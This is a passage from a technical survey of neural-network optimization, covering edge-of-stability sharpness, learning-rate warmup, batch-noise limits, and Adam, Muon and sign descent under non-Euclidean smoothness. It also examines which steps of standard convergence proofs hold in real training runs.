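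A low directional sharpness does not make a learning rate safe for repeated use. For the loss $\tfrac12(100x^2+y^2)$, the gradient at $(0.001, 1)$ is $(0.1, 1)$. The sharpness is 100, but the directional sharpness there is only 1.98. A step with $\eta = 1$ lowers the loss from 0.50 to 0.49. A second step raises it to about 4,800, because the first step moved $x$ from 0.001 to $-0.099$, about a hundred times further from the minimum along that axis.

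Critical sharpness estimates the same quantity without computing a Hessian. Kalra and colleagues define the critical learning rate $\eta_c$ as the smallest one at which the next step would raise the loss, and the critical sharpness as $2/\eta_c$. To find $\eta_c$, they start from the previous estimate and double or halve it until the loss after the step crosses the current loss, which usually takes one or two tries. Then they bisect the interval about four times. The search takes only 5 to 6 forward passes and no second derivatives, so it works with fast attention software that cannot compute them.

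In the 100-million-parameter model, critical sharpness followed the preconditioned sharpness but stayed below the threshold while the learning rate was constant, as expected of an average over eigenvalues. The match was worse in a small image classifier trained with full batches, where the sharpness climbed steadily while critical sharpness stayed almost flat and then jumped to the threshold. Progressive sharpening can therefore be under way even when critical sharpness is flat.

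### Sharpness in a 7-billion-parameter model

Kalra and colleagues applied the line search to published checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. Its developers pre-trained it on 4 trillion tokens, raising the learning rate for 2,000 steps and then lowering it along a cosine curve. They then mid-trained it on 50 billion tokens of more carefully selected text, lowering the learning rate linearly to zero. Critical sharpness fell quickly at the start of pre-training, then rose through the rest of pre-training and all of mid-training.

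This rise is expected if the model trains at the edge of stability, because a falling learning rate raises the threshold. But the measurements don't show how close the model was to that threshold. Kalra and colleagues used batches of 65,000 tokens, about one-sixtieth the size used in the original training. They also had to rebuild Adam's running averages by processing 100 batches with the weights held fixed. Smaller batches have noisier gradients, which enlarge Adam's denominators and so probably lower the readings, so the trend is more reliable than the values.

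The same line search can show how training on one kind of text affects the loss on another. Kalra and colleagues computed OLMo's update directions on mixtures of web text and math, then searched for the step size at which each of several losses began to rise. At about 70 percent web text, no loss began to rise at a much smaller step size than the others. When they trained the model on a billion tokens, about 60 percent web text gave the best compromise between math and general knowledge. Accuracy on math alone was usually highest at learning rates above the point where the web-text loss began to rise.

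In 2024, Roulet and colleagues tried setting the learning rate to $2/\lambda_{\text{dir}}$ at every step. Kalra and colleagues report that this can beat a constant learning rate, but not a standard schedule with warmup and decay.

### The first steps and warmup

Early training seems to contradict progressive sharpening. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMA-style models with 93 and 170 million parameters, using AdamW and batches of 7.8 million tokens. The sharpness of the plain Hessian was very low at initialization, jumped after the first update and then decayed. They found the same decay in GPT-2, in models with 270 and 530 million parameters, and with the optimizers Lion and Adam-mini.

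Zhou and colleagues shortened warmup to 16 steps and varied the peak learning rate from $2^{-11}$ to $2^{-7}$ (about 0.0005 to 0.008). In every run, the loss stopped falling around the end of warmup, and higher peak rates caused larger spikes. The spikes also occurred with Muon, so Adam's behavior in its first steps cannot fully explain them. Starting at the full learning rate with a much smaller batch made the spikes worse.

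They then tuned the warmup length for each peak learning rate. From $2^{-11}$ to $2^{-8}$, a higher peak needed a proportionally longer warmup. This would be expected if sharpness decays as $C/t$, where $t$ is the step number. The highest stable learning rate would then grow in proportion to $t$, as does the learning rate $\eta t/T$ in a linear warmup to peak $\eta$ over $T$ steps. Without momentum, the warmup would stay within the stability limit when $T \ge C\eta/2$. The proportionality did not hold at the highest peak, $2^{-7}$, where the best length was 1,024 steps, the same as at $2^{-8}$, instead of 2,048.

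Zhou and colleagues treat the decay of sharpness as a property of early training, so warmup has to last until the sharpness has fallen. Their curves don't establish this, because the runs used a 16-step warmup and a peak learning rate of $2^{-10}$. The learning rate may itself have pushed the sharpness down, as in the two-weight example. Measuring sharpness in a run with a tiny constant learning rate would separate the two explanations. They also measured the sharpness of the plain Hessian, although Adam's stability depends on that of the preconditioned one. Kalra and colleagues measured the preconditioned sharpness and saw it fall during warmup too.

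The early fall and the later rise are compatible if progressive sharpening operates only below the threshold:

| Phase | Learning rate | Stability threshold | Measured sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First update | near zero | very high | jumps |
| Warmup | rising | falling | falls |
| Constant stage | constant | constant | rises to the threshold, then oscillates near it |
| Decay | falling | rising | rises again |

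Much of this evidence comes from models of about 100 million parameters trained with large batches. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Does LLM Pre-training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* that after a moderate drop in the learning rate, the highest stable learning rate could fall toward the one in use, bringing training back toward the edge of stability. After a large enough drop, training stayed well inside the stable range for the rest of the run.

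### Noise as a second limit

With small batches, the variation between batches also limits the learning rate. Suppose one example in a hundred has the loss $50x^2$ and the others have zero loss everywhere. The average curvature is 1, so full-batch gradient descent is stable up to $\eta = 2$. With random batches of size $B$, each step multiplies the expected value of $x^2$ by $(1-\eta)^2 + 99\eta^2/B$, which stays at or below one when

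$$\eta \le \frac{2B}{B + 99} .$$

The limit is 0.02 at a batch size of 1, 0.79 at 64 and 1.82 at 1,024. For small batches it is nearly proportional to $B$, so the ratio $\eta/B$ determines whether the run is stable. For large batches it levels off at 2, the value that the average curvature alone would give. A run close to the noise limit is at a stochastic edge of stability, and its sharpness can be far below $2/\eta$.

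The ratio $\eta/B$ also appears in the second half of the study by Zhou and colleagues. In the limit of very small steps, they model late training as a random walk that settles in one of several basins. The walk favors basins with a low value of

$$f(\theta^*) + \tfrac{\tau}{2}\log\det \nabla^2 f(\theta^*),$$

where $\theta^*$ is the bottom of the basin and the noise level $\tau$ is proportional to $\eta/B$. More noise therefore favors flatter basins, even if their loss is higher. In their 170-million-parameter model, smaller batches did lead to flatter surroundings and larger batches to a lower loss after the same number of steps. They judged flatness along a random direction, which reflects the average curvature of all parameters and says little about the sharpness.

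A comparison of schedules more directly supports the role of the ratio of learning rate to batch size. Loss curves were nearly identical when the schedule divided the learning rate by 16, multiplied the batch size by 16, or divided the learning rate by 4 and multiplied the batch size by 4. Dividing the learning rate by 4 without changing the batch size gave a different curve.

### Do small batches train at the edge?

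Cai and colleagues tested more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of models with 43 to 787 million parameters. (Meterez and colleagues describe the study as reaching 1.7 billion, apparently from an earlier version.) At each checkpoint, Cai and colleagues replaced each batch's loss with its quadratic approximation, froze Adam's denominators, and simulated 25 to 50 further steps at a range of learning rates. They counted a checkpoint as at the edge if the lowest learning rate that made the simulation diverge was within 10 percent of the one used in training.

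Negative curvature complicates such a test. Gradient descent on a quadratic with any direction of negative curvature diverges at every learning rate, although the real run does not. Cai and colleagues call this the edge of convexity when the negative curvature is small, typically below a tenth of the largest positive curvature in their runs. They canceled the negative curvature by adding a penalty estimated to be just strong enough to make the average curvature nonnegative. At the one checkpoint where they varied the penalty, they saw no sharp transition without it, but still saw one when the penalty was larger than estimated.

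Meterez and colleagues had found much larger negative eigenvalues in the preconditioned Hessian than Cai and colleagues did. Part of the difference may come from the data, since Cai's team removed text containing rarely trained tokens, and these tokens can distort the preconditioned curvature. The two teams also estimated the negative eigenvalues in different ways.

With batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences, much of training was at the edge, but with batches of 256, the simulations after the early phase stayed bounded at every learning rate tested. The batch size at which the edge appeared differed between datasets and tended to be larger where bigger batches could still reach nearly the best final loss. A very high peak learning rate took training past the edge. At a peak of 0.04, the simulations exploded at about a tenth of the learning rate in use, and the final loss was worse.

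Meterez and colleagues reached a different conclusion about small batches by varying the batch size as well as the learning rate. They started from checkpoints of the same 150-million-parameter runs whose spectra they had probed. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, using the Gauss-Newton matrix instead of the Hessian to remove negative curvature, and froze Adam's denominators. They then trained on this quadratic with the learning rate and the batch size each multiplied by ¼, ½, 1, 2 or 4, except that they never reduced a batch size of 1. They ran each combination with ten different data orders, for a tenth of the original token budget or until the loss reached 100. Before training, they removed the 1 percent of sequences with the most extreme curvature, because otherwise a single spike made nearly every run diverge.

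At batch sizes of 1 and 64, runs became unstable at a constant ratio of learning rate to batch size. At 1,024, stability depended only on the learning rate. As in the one-in-a-hundred example, noise set the limit for small batches and average curvature set it for large ones. Some runs diverged at the original settings, but halving the learning rate always made them stable. Meterez and colleagues conclude that, at every batch size, most of training takes place within a factor of two of an edge of stability.

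### Steps or tokens

Meterez and colleagues argue that Cai and colleagues missed the stochastic edge because their simulations were too short. Cai and colleagues ran 50 steps with batches of 256 sequences, which cover about 13 million tokens. Meterez and colleagues used 300 million tokens, which is about 290 steps at a batch size of 1,024, 4,600 at 64 and 290,000 at 1. An oscillation that grows by 1 percent per step grows by only 64 percent in 50 steps, but about 18-fold in 290 steps and by a factor of nearly $10^{20}$ in 4,600. Short simulations can also miss rare events. In the one-in-a-hundred example with a batch size of 1, a 50-step simulation has a 61 percent chance of never sampling the steep example.

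The objection is sound, but fixing the number of tokens isn't neutral either, because it gives small batches far more steps in which to diverge. The quadratic may also stop matching real training long before those steps are over. At the checkpoint after 10 percent of training, the quadratic predicted the real decrease in loss for at most 0.3 percent of the token budget, whereas the stability test ran for 10 percent. The test is more convincing late in training, when the predictions held for much longer.

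The two teams also use different standards for being near the edge. A run that would become unstable at 1.8 times its learning rate counts as near the edge for Meterez and colleagues but as stable for Cai and colleagues. The meaning of "unstable" is also unsettled when noise dominates. Suppose each step multiplies $x$ by either 0 or $-2$, with equal probability. The expected value of $x^2$ doubles at every step, yet almost every run soon reaches zero and stays there. Meterez and colleagues found some stable settings that became unstable when they halved both the learning rate and the batch size. This should not happen if stability depends on the expected square, which Cai and colleagues use to define their critical learning rate.

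Researchers could settle much of the disagreement by extending the simulations of Cai and colleagues to thousands of steps at small batch sizes, with learning rates less than a factor of two apart. The two teams largely agree about large batches, where both find that training runs at the edge set by average curvature.

### What changes under Muon

Muon equalizes the singular values of each matrix update, so every update has a fixed size. In one dimension, it moves $x$ by exactly $\eta$, whatever the gradient. On the parabola $\tfrac L2x^2$, a step from $\eta/2$ to $-\eta/2$ leaves the loss unchanged for any curvature $L$. Dividing the curvature by the size of the gradient recovers the limit of $2/\eta$, since $L/(L|x|) = 1/|x|$ equals $2/\eta$ at $|x| = \eta/2$. This normalized curvature rises as the gradient shrinks, so it can reach $2/\eta$ even if the Hessian never changes.

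*Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied language models with 22 million, 130 million and 1 billion parameters, mostly using Muon without momentum. For gradient descent on a parabola, three things happen at the same learning rate: the sharpness equals $2/\eta$, a step leaves the loss unchanged, and each update exactly reverses the previous one. Under Muon, these three things did not coincide.

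- In the 130-million-parameter model, the largest normalized curvature over all updates of the permitted size approached $2/\eta$ while the learning rate was constant.
- The normalized curvature along the actual updates was much smaller. It settled near $2\rho/\eta$, the level at which a step leaves the loss unchanged on average. Here $\rho$ is the fraction of the possible first-order decrease that remains when Muon uses a noisy batch gradient.
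- Successive updates were almost perpendicular. The median cosine between them was between $-0.05$ and $-0.03$, compared with $-1$ for an exact reversal.

The second result is not very surprising, because Muon's steps don't shrink with the gradient. If the curvature stayed well below $2\rho/\eta$, the loss would drop substantially at every step, which cannot continue for long. Chen and colleagues prove that if the gradients don't shrink too fast, the curvature along the updates cannot stay below that level by a fixed margin forever. Practical versions of Muon use momentum, which changed the direction of the updates. With a momentum of 0.95, the median cosine was $+0.71$, but the curvature along the updates still stayed near the level at which the loss doesn't change.

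Chen and colleagues tested the learning rate's influence more directly by changing it mid-run. At step 7,000 of a 130-million-parameter run, they halved it in one copy and doubled it in another. Immediately afterward, the curvature along the updates was 50 percent below the level at which a step leaves the loss unchanged in the first copy, and 88 percent above that level in the second. After 1,000 more steps, the gap had shrunk to 9 percent in the first copy and less than 1 percent in the second. The copy with the doubled learning rate initially took steps that raised the loss on average, but it had the lower validation loss after the final learning rate decay.

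## Smoothness under other measures of distance

The smoothness constant $L$ bounds how much the gradient can change per unit of distance, so it depends on how distance is measured. The constants so far use the Euclidean norm, which suits gradient descent. Adam and Muon compute their steps differently, and a loss that looks badly behaved in the Euclidean norm can look better in a norm that matches those steps.

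### Norms and their duals

A norm $\|s\|$ assigns a length to every step $s$. Its dual norm measures gradients by the steepest slope available to a step of length one:

$$\|g\|_* = \max_{\|s\| \le 1} g^\top s .$$

The Euclidean norm is its own dual. The max norm $\|s\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry of the step, and its dual is the sum of absolute entries, $\|g\|_1$, because the best step moves every coordinate by one in the helpful direction. A function is $L$-smooth with respect to a norm if

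$$\|\nabla f(a) - \nabla f(b)\|_* \le L\|a - b\| \quad \text{for all } a, b.$$

The descent lemma carries over, with the new norm in its curvature term, because $s^\top g$ is never larger than $\|s\|\,\|g\|_*$.

Sign descent, which is Adam with $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = \epsilon = 0$, moves every parameter by $\eta$. Its step therefore has max norm $\eta$ and lowers the loss by at least $\eta\|g\|_1 - \tfrac12L_\infty\eta^2$, where $L_\infty$ is the smoothness constant in the max norm. With the best $\eta$ for each method, the guaranteed decreases are

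$$\frac{\|g\|_2^2}{2L_2} \ \text{ for gradient descent,} \qquad \frac{\|g\|_1^2}{2L_\infty} \ \text{ for sign descent.}$$

With $d$ parameters, $L_\infty$ is between 1 and $d$ times $L_2$, and $\|g\|_1^2$ is between 1 and $d$ times $\|g\|_2^2$. Sign descent has the better guarantee when $\|g\|_1^2 / \|g\|_2^2$ is larger than $L_\infty / L_2$, which requires a gradient spread over many parameters and a Hessian with few large entries.

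### One steep direction among a hundred

For a quadratic in 100 parameters whose Hessian is diagonal, with one entry of 100 and 99 entries of 1, the Euclidean constant $L_2$ is 100. The max-norm constant $L_\infty$ is the sum of the entries, 199, because a step of max norm one can move every coordinate by one at the same time.

If every partial derivative is 1 or $-1$, then $\|g\|_2^2 = 100$ and $\|g\|_1^2 = 10{,}000$. The guaranteed decrease is 0.5 for gradient descent and 25 for sign descent, about 50 times as much, even though sign descent's smoothness constant is nearly twice as large. If only one partial derivative is nonzero, the two squared norms are equal, and the guaranteed decrease for sign descent is about half that for gradient descent.

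Rotating the axes so that the steep direction points equally along all 100 coordinates gives a Hessian with 1.99 in each diagonal position and 0.99 everywhere else. Its eigenvalues are the same, so $L_2$ is still 100, but $L_\infty$ rises to 10,000, the sum of all the entries. Since $\|g\|_1^2$ is at most $100\,\|g\|_2^2$, sign descent no longer has a better guarantee for any gradient.

If the error is 1 along each of the 100 eigenvectors, the steep direction contributes 10 to every partial derivative, while the other 99 together typically contribute about 1. The steep direction therefore determines almost all the signs, and the step barely reduces the other errors. This rotation is an extreme case, chosen to make all the entries of the steep eigenvector equal. Reordering the coordinates is also a rotation (up to a reflection), but it has no effect on sign descent.

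### Rotating GPT-2

Rotating the loss also tests experimentally whether Adam's advantage depends on the coordinate axes. SGD's path rotates with the loss, so its loss curve doesn't change. If Adam gets slower, its advantage must depend on the original axes. Assumptions that ignore the axes, including the standard smoothness condition and the original $(L_0, L_1)$ condition, can't explain such an advantage.

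In *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024) trained a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters for 100,000 steps using Adam, Adam on a randomly rotated loss (rotated Adam), and AdaSGD, which replaces Adam's separate denominators with one shared by all parameters. Adam was fastest, followed by AdaSGD and then rotated Adam. Tripling the peak learning rate helped Adam, made rotated Adam worse and caused AdaSGD to fail completely.

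They also estimated the sum of the absolute values of all Hessian entries, called the (1,1)-norm, which is an upper bound on the local value of $L_\infty$. To do this, they multiplied the Hessian by random vectors with Cauchy-distributed entries. For each row, the median absolute value of the products approaches the sum of that row's absolute entries, so the sum of these medians estimates the norm. For AdaSGD, the corresponding quantity is $d$ times the sharpness. The table appears to give both quantities divided by $d$.

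| | Norm, GPT-2 | Norm, ResNet18 | Training loss, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2.35 | 0.0036 | 0.036 |
| AdaSGD | 4.24 | 1.54 | 0.079 |
| Rotated Adam | 14.37 | 0.99 | 0.049 |

In both networks, a smaller norm goes with faster training, even though the order of AdaSGD and rotated Adam reverses between them. The size of the norm is much less informative about how much the loss changes. Rotation raised the norm about sixfold on GPT-2 and about 270-fold on ResNet18, where the loss rose only from 0.036 to 0.049. Xie and colleagues also measured each norm at the last checkpoint of its own run, so the differences reflect both the rotation and the different parameters each run reached.

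The (1,1)-norm can also be a loose upper bound on $L_\infty$. The true $L_\infty$ divided by $d$ cannot exceed the sharpness, but in a quadratic test with 1,000 variables and a sharpness of 1, the (1,1)-norm divided by $d$ reached 2.6 after a strong rotation. The norm adds the absolute values of all entries, but a random rotation gives the off-diagonal entries mixed signs, and some of their contributions cancel for any single step.

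The theory explains less about noisy training. Xie and colleagues prove convergence for Adam with $\beta_1 = 0$, using a separate smoothness constant for each coordinate. With exact gradients, the bound depends on the sum of these constants. With noise, the dominant term in long runs contains only the noise level, so the better smoothness constant matters mainly when noise is small. This fits the earlier evidence that Adam's lead over SGD grows with the batch size.

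### Which axes matter

In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), Maes, Zhang and colleagues varied how much of the network each rotation mixed. Rotating all parameters together slowed Adam by 16 percent on GPT-2 and by 96 percent on a small image Transformer, but had little effect on ResNet-50. The image Transformer was trained on ImageNet, whose classes are nearly balanced, so rare classes cannot be the only reason rotation slows Adam.

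Rotating each layer separately did less harm than rotating all the parameters together. Rotating only the weights that lead into the same neuron did no significant harm, and GPT-2 improved slightly. Adam therefore seems to gain little from having different step sizes within a neuron, which is also why Adam-mini can use one step size per row. When Maes and colleagues rotated the axes to align with the singular vectors of each layer's gradient, updating the rotation every 200 steps, GPT-2 trained noticeably faster than with the original axes.

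They then checked whether three conditions from the literature get better or worse under the same rotations that make Adam perform better or worse. None of the three fully matched the changes in Adam's performance.

- Some proofs assume a bound on the largest entry of the gradient. At the checkpoint from normal training, a global rotation lowered this bound from 0.883 to 0.015, which wrongly predicts that Adam should improve.
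- Hessian entries linking weights of the same neuron were much larger than the rest, as a block-diagonal Hessian would require. But there are far more entries linking different layers, and together these contributed most to the change in the gradient. Along Adam's update, their average contribution was about 15 times that of the other weights in the same layer. These are signed averages, so some contributions may have canceled.
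- The (1,1)-norm rose under global rotation and fell under the helpful one, as it should. But it also rose when the rotation stayed within neurons, where Adam did slightly better.

The last result is stronger evidence against the (1,1)-norm than against max-norm smoothness itself. The (1,1)-norm is only an upper bound on $L_\infty$, so it can rise while $L_\infty$ stays the same. Maes and colleagues used it because $L_\infty$ is hard to estimate directly, so it is unknown whether $L_\infty$ would have passed the test.

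### The matrix version

For a weight matrix, a natural measure of an update is its largest singular value, which is the most the update can change the layer's output for an input of length one. The dual norm is the sum of the gradient's singular values. If the gradient has the singular value decomposition $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, the best step of length $t$ is

$$-t\,UV^\top .$$

Steepest descent under the spectral norm gives Muon's update without momentum, with all nonzero singular values set equal. The comparison with gradient descent works as before, with singular values in place of coordinates. The squared dual norm is 100 times the squared Euclidean norm when the gradient has 100 equal nonzero singular values, and the two are equal when it has only one.

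Rotating a layer's input or output space leaves the singular values unchanged, so this method, unlike sign descent, doesn't depend on the axes of either space. It still depends on how the parameters are divided into matrices.

Muon leaves the first and last layers to another optimizer, such as Adam. Scion extends Muon's approach to every layer by choosing a norm for each. In a language model's Transformer blocks, the norm is the largest singular value, rescaled for the matrix's shape. For the embedding and output weights, it is the largest absolute entry, which gives a sign step.

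### Clipping in any norm

Sign descent and Muon with a fixed $\eta$ take steps of fixed length. They have no stability limit like $2/L$, but they cannot settle at a minimum. Xie and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps of sign descent, the smallest gradient norm $\|g\|_1$ is at most

$$\frac{\Delta}{T\eta} + \frac{L_\infty\eta}{2},$$

and the second term stays however long the run is. Gradient descent has the opposite problem, since its steps shrink near a minimum but are unsafe where the gradient is large.

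Clipping combines the two, and Pethick, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Gradient Norm Clipping & Non-Euclidean (L0, L1)-Smoothness*, extend it to any norm. Their method keeps the direction of the fixed-length step and multiplies its length by $\min(\rho, \|g\|_*)$, where $\rho$ is the clipping threshold. For sign descent the update becomes

$$-\gamma\,\min(\rho, \|g\|_1)\,\mathrm{sign}(g) .$$

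All parameters still move equally far, but the steps shrink once $\|g\|_1$ falls below $\rho$. If the size of a whole network's update is measured by its largest layer update, the dual norm is a sum over layers, so every layer's gradient affects how far each layer moves.

The $(L_0, L_1)$ condition also generalizes, with the dual norm in place of the Euclidean gradient norm. For exact gradients, Pethick and colleagues prove convergence when $\gamma \le 1/(L_0 + \rho L_1)$. With $\rho = L_0/L_1$ and the largest step size this allows, $\gamma = 1/(2L_0)$, the smallest gradient norm after $n$ steps is at most

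$$\sqrt{\frac{2L_0\Delta}{n}} + \frac{4L_1\Delta}{n} .$$

(Their version of this special case uses $\gamma = 1/L_0$, twice the largest value the condition permits.) As with ordinary clipping, the term with $L_1$ shrinks faster.

### Separate constants for each layer

Because curvature differs so much between blocks of parameters, *Gluon* gives each layer $i$ its own norm and its own pair of constants. The layer-wise condition is

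$$\|\nabla_i f(X) - \nabla_i f(Y)\|_{(i)*} \le \left(L^0_i + L^1_i\|\nabla_i f(X)\|_{(i)*}\right)\|X_i - Y_i\|_{(i)} ,$$

where $X_i$ is the weight matrix of layer $i$ and $\nabla_i f$ its gradient. The step length that follows from it is

$$t_i = \frac{\|\nabla_i f\|_{(i)*}}{L^0_i + L^1_i\|\nabla_i f\|_{(i)*}} .$$

If $L^0_i$ is close to zero, this is simply $1/L^1_i$, a fixed step length like those of Muon and Scion.

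Taken literally, the condition cannot hold for a Transformer. If $X$ and $Y$ differ only in a layer other than $i$, the right side is zero, so the gradient of layer $i$ must be the same at both points. Even the simple loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ violates this, because moving from $(a,b)=(1,1)$ to $(1,2)$ changes the derivative with respect to $a$ from 0 to 2. In the thesis *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning*, which contains a later version of the theory, Shulgin (2026) points out that the proofs apply the condition only to consecutive points of a run. All layers move between such points, so the constants can account for the curvature between layers, but they then depend on how far the other layers move.

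The main test used a NanoGPT with 124 million parameters, trained on web text for 5,000 steps with unconstrained Scion and constant step lengths. The fitted $L^0_i$ was close to zero throughout.

| | Fitted $L^1_i$ | Prescribed step | Tuned step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding and output (shared weights) | 1.3 | 0.77 | 1.08 |
| Transformer blocks | about 70 | 0.014 | 0.018 |

The fitted lines followed the measured smoothness closely. The relative squared error was about ten times larger with Euclidean norms for each layer. *Gluon* presents the close match between prescribed and tuned steps as evidence that theory could replace tuning. Shulgin claims only that the theory captures the relative sizes of the tuned steps.

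### A property of the loss or of the steps?

The match is weak evidence for the rule because the constants come from a run that already used the tuned steps. Each smoothness reading is the size of the difference between gradients from two different batches, divided by the step length $t$. If noise dominates both gradients, their difference is about $\sqrt2$ times as large as either one, so the reading is about $\sqrt2\,\|g\|_*/t$. Fitting a line to such readings gives $L^0 = 0$ and $L^1 = \sqrt2/t$ whatever the curvature, and the rule $1/L^1$ would then prescribe about 70 percent of whatever step length the run had used. For the tuned steps, $\sqrt2/t$ is 1.31 for the embedding and 79 for the Transformer blocks, close to the fitted 1.3 and 70.

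Even without noise, the inequality is hard to violate along such a run, because the norm of the difference between two gradients is never larger than the sum of their norms. If the gradient norm changes little from one step to the next, any run with steps of fixed length $t$ satisfies the inequality between consecutive points with $L^0 = 0$ and $L^1 \approx 2/t$. A fitted $L^1$ is therefore not very informative about the loss unless it is well below $2/t$. $L^0$ also cannot be exactly zero in general, because a layer whose gradient vanished at one point would then have zero gradient everywhere.

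*Gluon* also reports a fit for a small image classifier trained with full-batch gradients, which have no sampling noise. The fitted $L^1$ was about 3 for most layers and 0.03 for the output layer. But this fit set $L^0$ to zero in advance, and the steps again had fixed lengths.

Changing the optimizer is a better check. On a NanoGPT trained with AdamW, the fitted $L^1$ for the embedding was 20 to 30 times smaller than for other layers, compared with about 54 times smaller under Scion. Shulgin takes the AdamW runs to confirm that the differences between layers are intrinsic to the loss landscape. The runs support the order of the layers, as does Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that embeddings are the flattest part of a language model. But the ratio changed by about a factor of two with the optimizer, and these readings also used different batches.

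A more direct test would start from one checkpoint, take steps of several lengths, and compute both gradients on the same large batch. If $L^1$ stayed the same as the steps got shorter, it would describe the loss near that checkpoint. If it grew in proportion to $1/t$, it would mostly reflect the step length.

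## Which steps of the standard proofs survive measurement

The inequalities in a convergence proof can hold even where its assumptions fail, so Tran and colleagues measured the inequalities directly, in the same training runs where they measured smoothness. They describe a typical convergence proof as two successive inequalities. The quantity of interest, such as the average loss gap, is at most some algebraic expression in the gradients and steps, and that expression is at most a bound that shrinks as the run gets longer. Most proofs rely on the same few expressions. If one of these has the wrong sign in a real run, changing the assumption behind it won't fix the proofs that use it.

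### Convexity along the path

The tangent to a convex function never rises above its graph. The convexity gap tests this for consecutive points of a run, using the same batch for all three terms:

$$\text{gap}_t = f(\theta_t) - f(\theta_{t-1}) - \nabla f(\theta_t)^\top(\theta_t - \theta_{t-1}) .$$

For a convex loss, the gap is never positive. Tran and colleagues measured a negative average gap for GPT-2 and for an image classifier on CIFAR-10. The average kept changing sign for BERT and was positive throughout for an ImageNet classifier.

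A negative gap is only weak evidence that the loss is convex. On a quadratic with Hessian $H$, the gap for a step $d$ is $-\tfrac12 d^\top H d$, so its sign only shows whether the surface curves upward along that step. For example, the saddle $\tfrac12(100x^2 - y^2)$ is not convex, but any step that moves mostly along $x$ has a negative gap.

Proofs that reach the lowest loss need convexity over longer distances. The convexity ratio compares the points of a run with a fixed endpoint $\theta^*$, here the final weights of an earlier run:

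$$\frac{\sum_t \nabla f(\theta_t)^\top(\theta_t - \theta^*)}{\sum_t \big(f(\theta_t) - f(\theta^*)\big)} .$$

If the loss $f$ is convex, the ratio of $\sum_t \langle \nabla f(x_t), x_t - x^*\rangle$ to $\sum_t (f(x_t) - f(x^*))$ is at least 1, where $x_t$ are the weights at step $t$ and $x^*$ is the endpoint. The usual analysis of SGD shows that the numerator grows no faster than $\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, so the average loss gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$. If the ratio is only $K$, with $K$ between 0 and 1, the same argument gives a bound $1/K$ times larger. For the function $|x|^p$, with the endpoint at its minimum, the ratio is exactly $p$, which is 2 for a parabola and 0.1 for the non-convex $|x|^{0.1}$.

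On CIFAR-10 the ratio stayed above 0.5 for SGD with momentum, and AdamW's path looked convex relative to the endpoint. For BERT the ratio was between 0.1 and 1 with both optimizers, so proofs for convex losses would still apply, with bounds up to ten times worse. For GPT-2 it was negative with both optimizers, so no value of $K$ makes those proofs apply. The ImageNet runs showed a similar lack of convexity.

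However, the ratio depends on which endpoint is used. The two-weight loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ has minima at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, which give the same network function. At $(0.5, 0.5)$, the ratio is 1.33 relative to $(1,1)$ and $-4$ relative to $(-1,-1)$. A Transformer has a huge number of such equivalent minima, because reordering its hidden neurons changes the weights but not the function. The negative ratio for GPT-2 is strong evidence against a convex loss, but a convex-style proof might still work with an endpoint closer to the run.

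### The sign that descent proofs predict

Proofs that do not assume convexity rely on the descent lemma. For a step $d = \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t$, let $a = -\nabla f(\theta_t)^\top d$ be the decrease in loss predicted from the gradient, and let $b = \tfrac L2\|d\|^2$ be the most that curvature can reduce this decrease. By the lemma, the loss falls by at least $a - b$.

Measuring $a$ is awkward because the step depends on the batch that produced it, so the gradient on that batch would make the step look better than it is. Tran and colleagues instead used the gradient at the new point, on the next batch. They call its product with the step the update correlation:

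$$\nabla f(\theta_{t+1}; z_{t+1})^\top(\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t) ,$$

where $z_{t+1}$ is the next batch. If the loss is $L$-smooth, the expected value is at most $-a + 2b$. With exact gradients, proofs usually choose steps for which $a \ge 2b$ (for gradient descent this means $\eta \le 1/L$), so the update correlation should not be positive.

It was negative on average on the convex test problems, but positive on average in almost every deep-learning run. The exception was GPT-2 on the Pile, but the average turned positive when Tran and colleagues shuffled the data or switched to C4, a dataset of web text. They do not settle on a cause. A likely cause is that neighboring batches in the unshuffled Pile resemble each other, so a step that helps on one batch also helps on the next.

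Assuming $(L_0, L_1)$-smoothness doesn't avoid the problem. It makes the penalty $b$ larger where the gradient is large, and the proofs shorten the step to restore $a \ge 2b$. But the update correlation contains no smoothness constant, and a positive value means that the slope along the step changed by more than $a$. Every valid penalty $b$ has to allow for that change, so the step violates $a \ge 2b$ under any smoothness condition, including those based on the loss gap.

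The loss can still fall when the update correlation is positive. On the parabola $\tfrac L2x^2$, gradient descent lowers the loss for every step size $\eta$ below $2/L$, but once $\eta$ exceeds $1/L$, the step overshoots the minimum and the update correlation is positive.

### An identity that needs no smoothness

The penalty $b$ is necessary because the gradient at one point doesn't determine how much the loss changes over a whole step. Cutkosky, Mehta and Orabona's *Optimal Stochastic Non-smooth Non-convex Optimization through Online-to-Non-convex Conversion* (2023) removes the resulting error on average by taking the gradient at a uniformly random point between the old and new weights. The expected inner product of this gradient with the step is exactly the change in the loss. *Optimal Algorithms for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with Constraints* (2026) uses the same method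 for problems with constraints. *Improving Online-to-Nonconvex Conversion for Smooth Optimization via Double Optimism* (2025) uses the midpoint instead, which removes the randomness but brings back an approximation error.

Practical optimizers compute gradients at the weights themselves, not at points in between. Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Random Scaling and Momentum for Non-smooth Non-convex Optimization*, solved this by randomizing the length of the step. The optimizer proposes a step $\Delta$ and moves by $s\Delta$, where $s$ is a random number with density $e^{-s}$ and mean 1. Let $\varphi(s) = f(\theta + s\Delta)$. Integrating by parts gives

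$$\int_0^\infty e^{-s}\big(\varphi(s) - \varphi(0)\big)\,ds = \int_0^\infty e^{-s}\varphi'(s)\,ds ,$$

because the boundary terms vanish unless the loss grows exponentially along the step. In terms of the loss, this is

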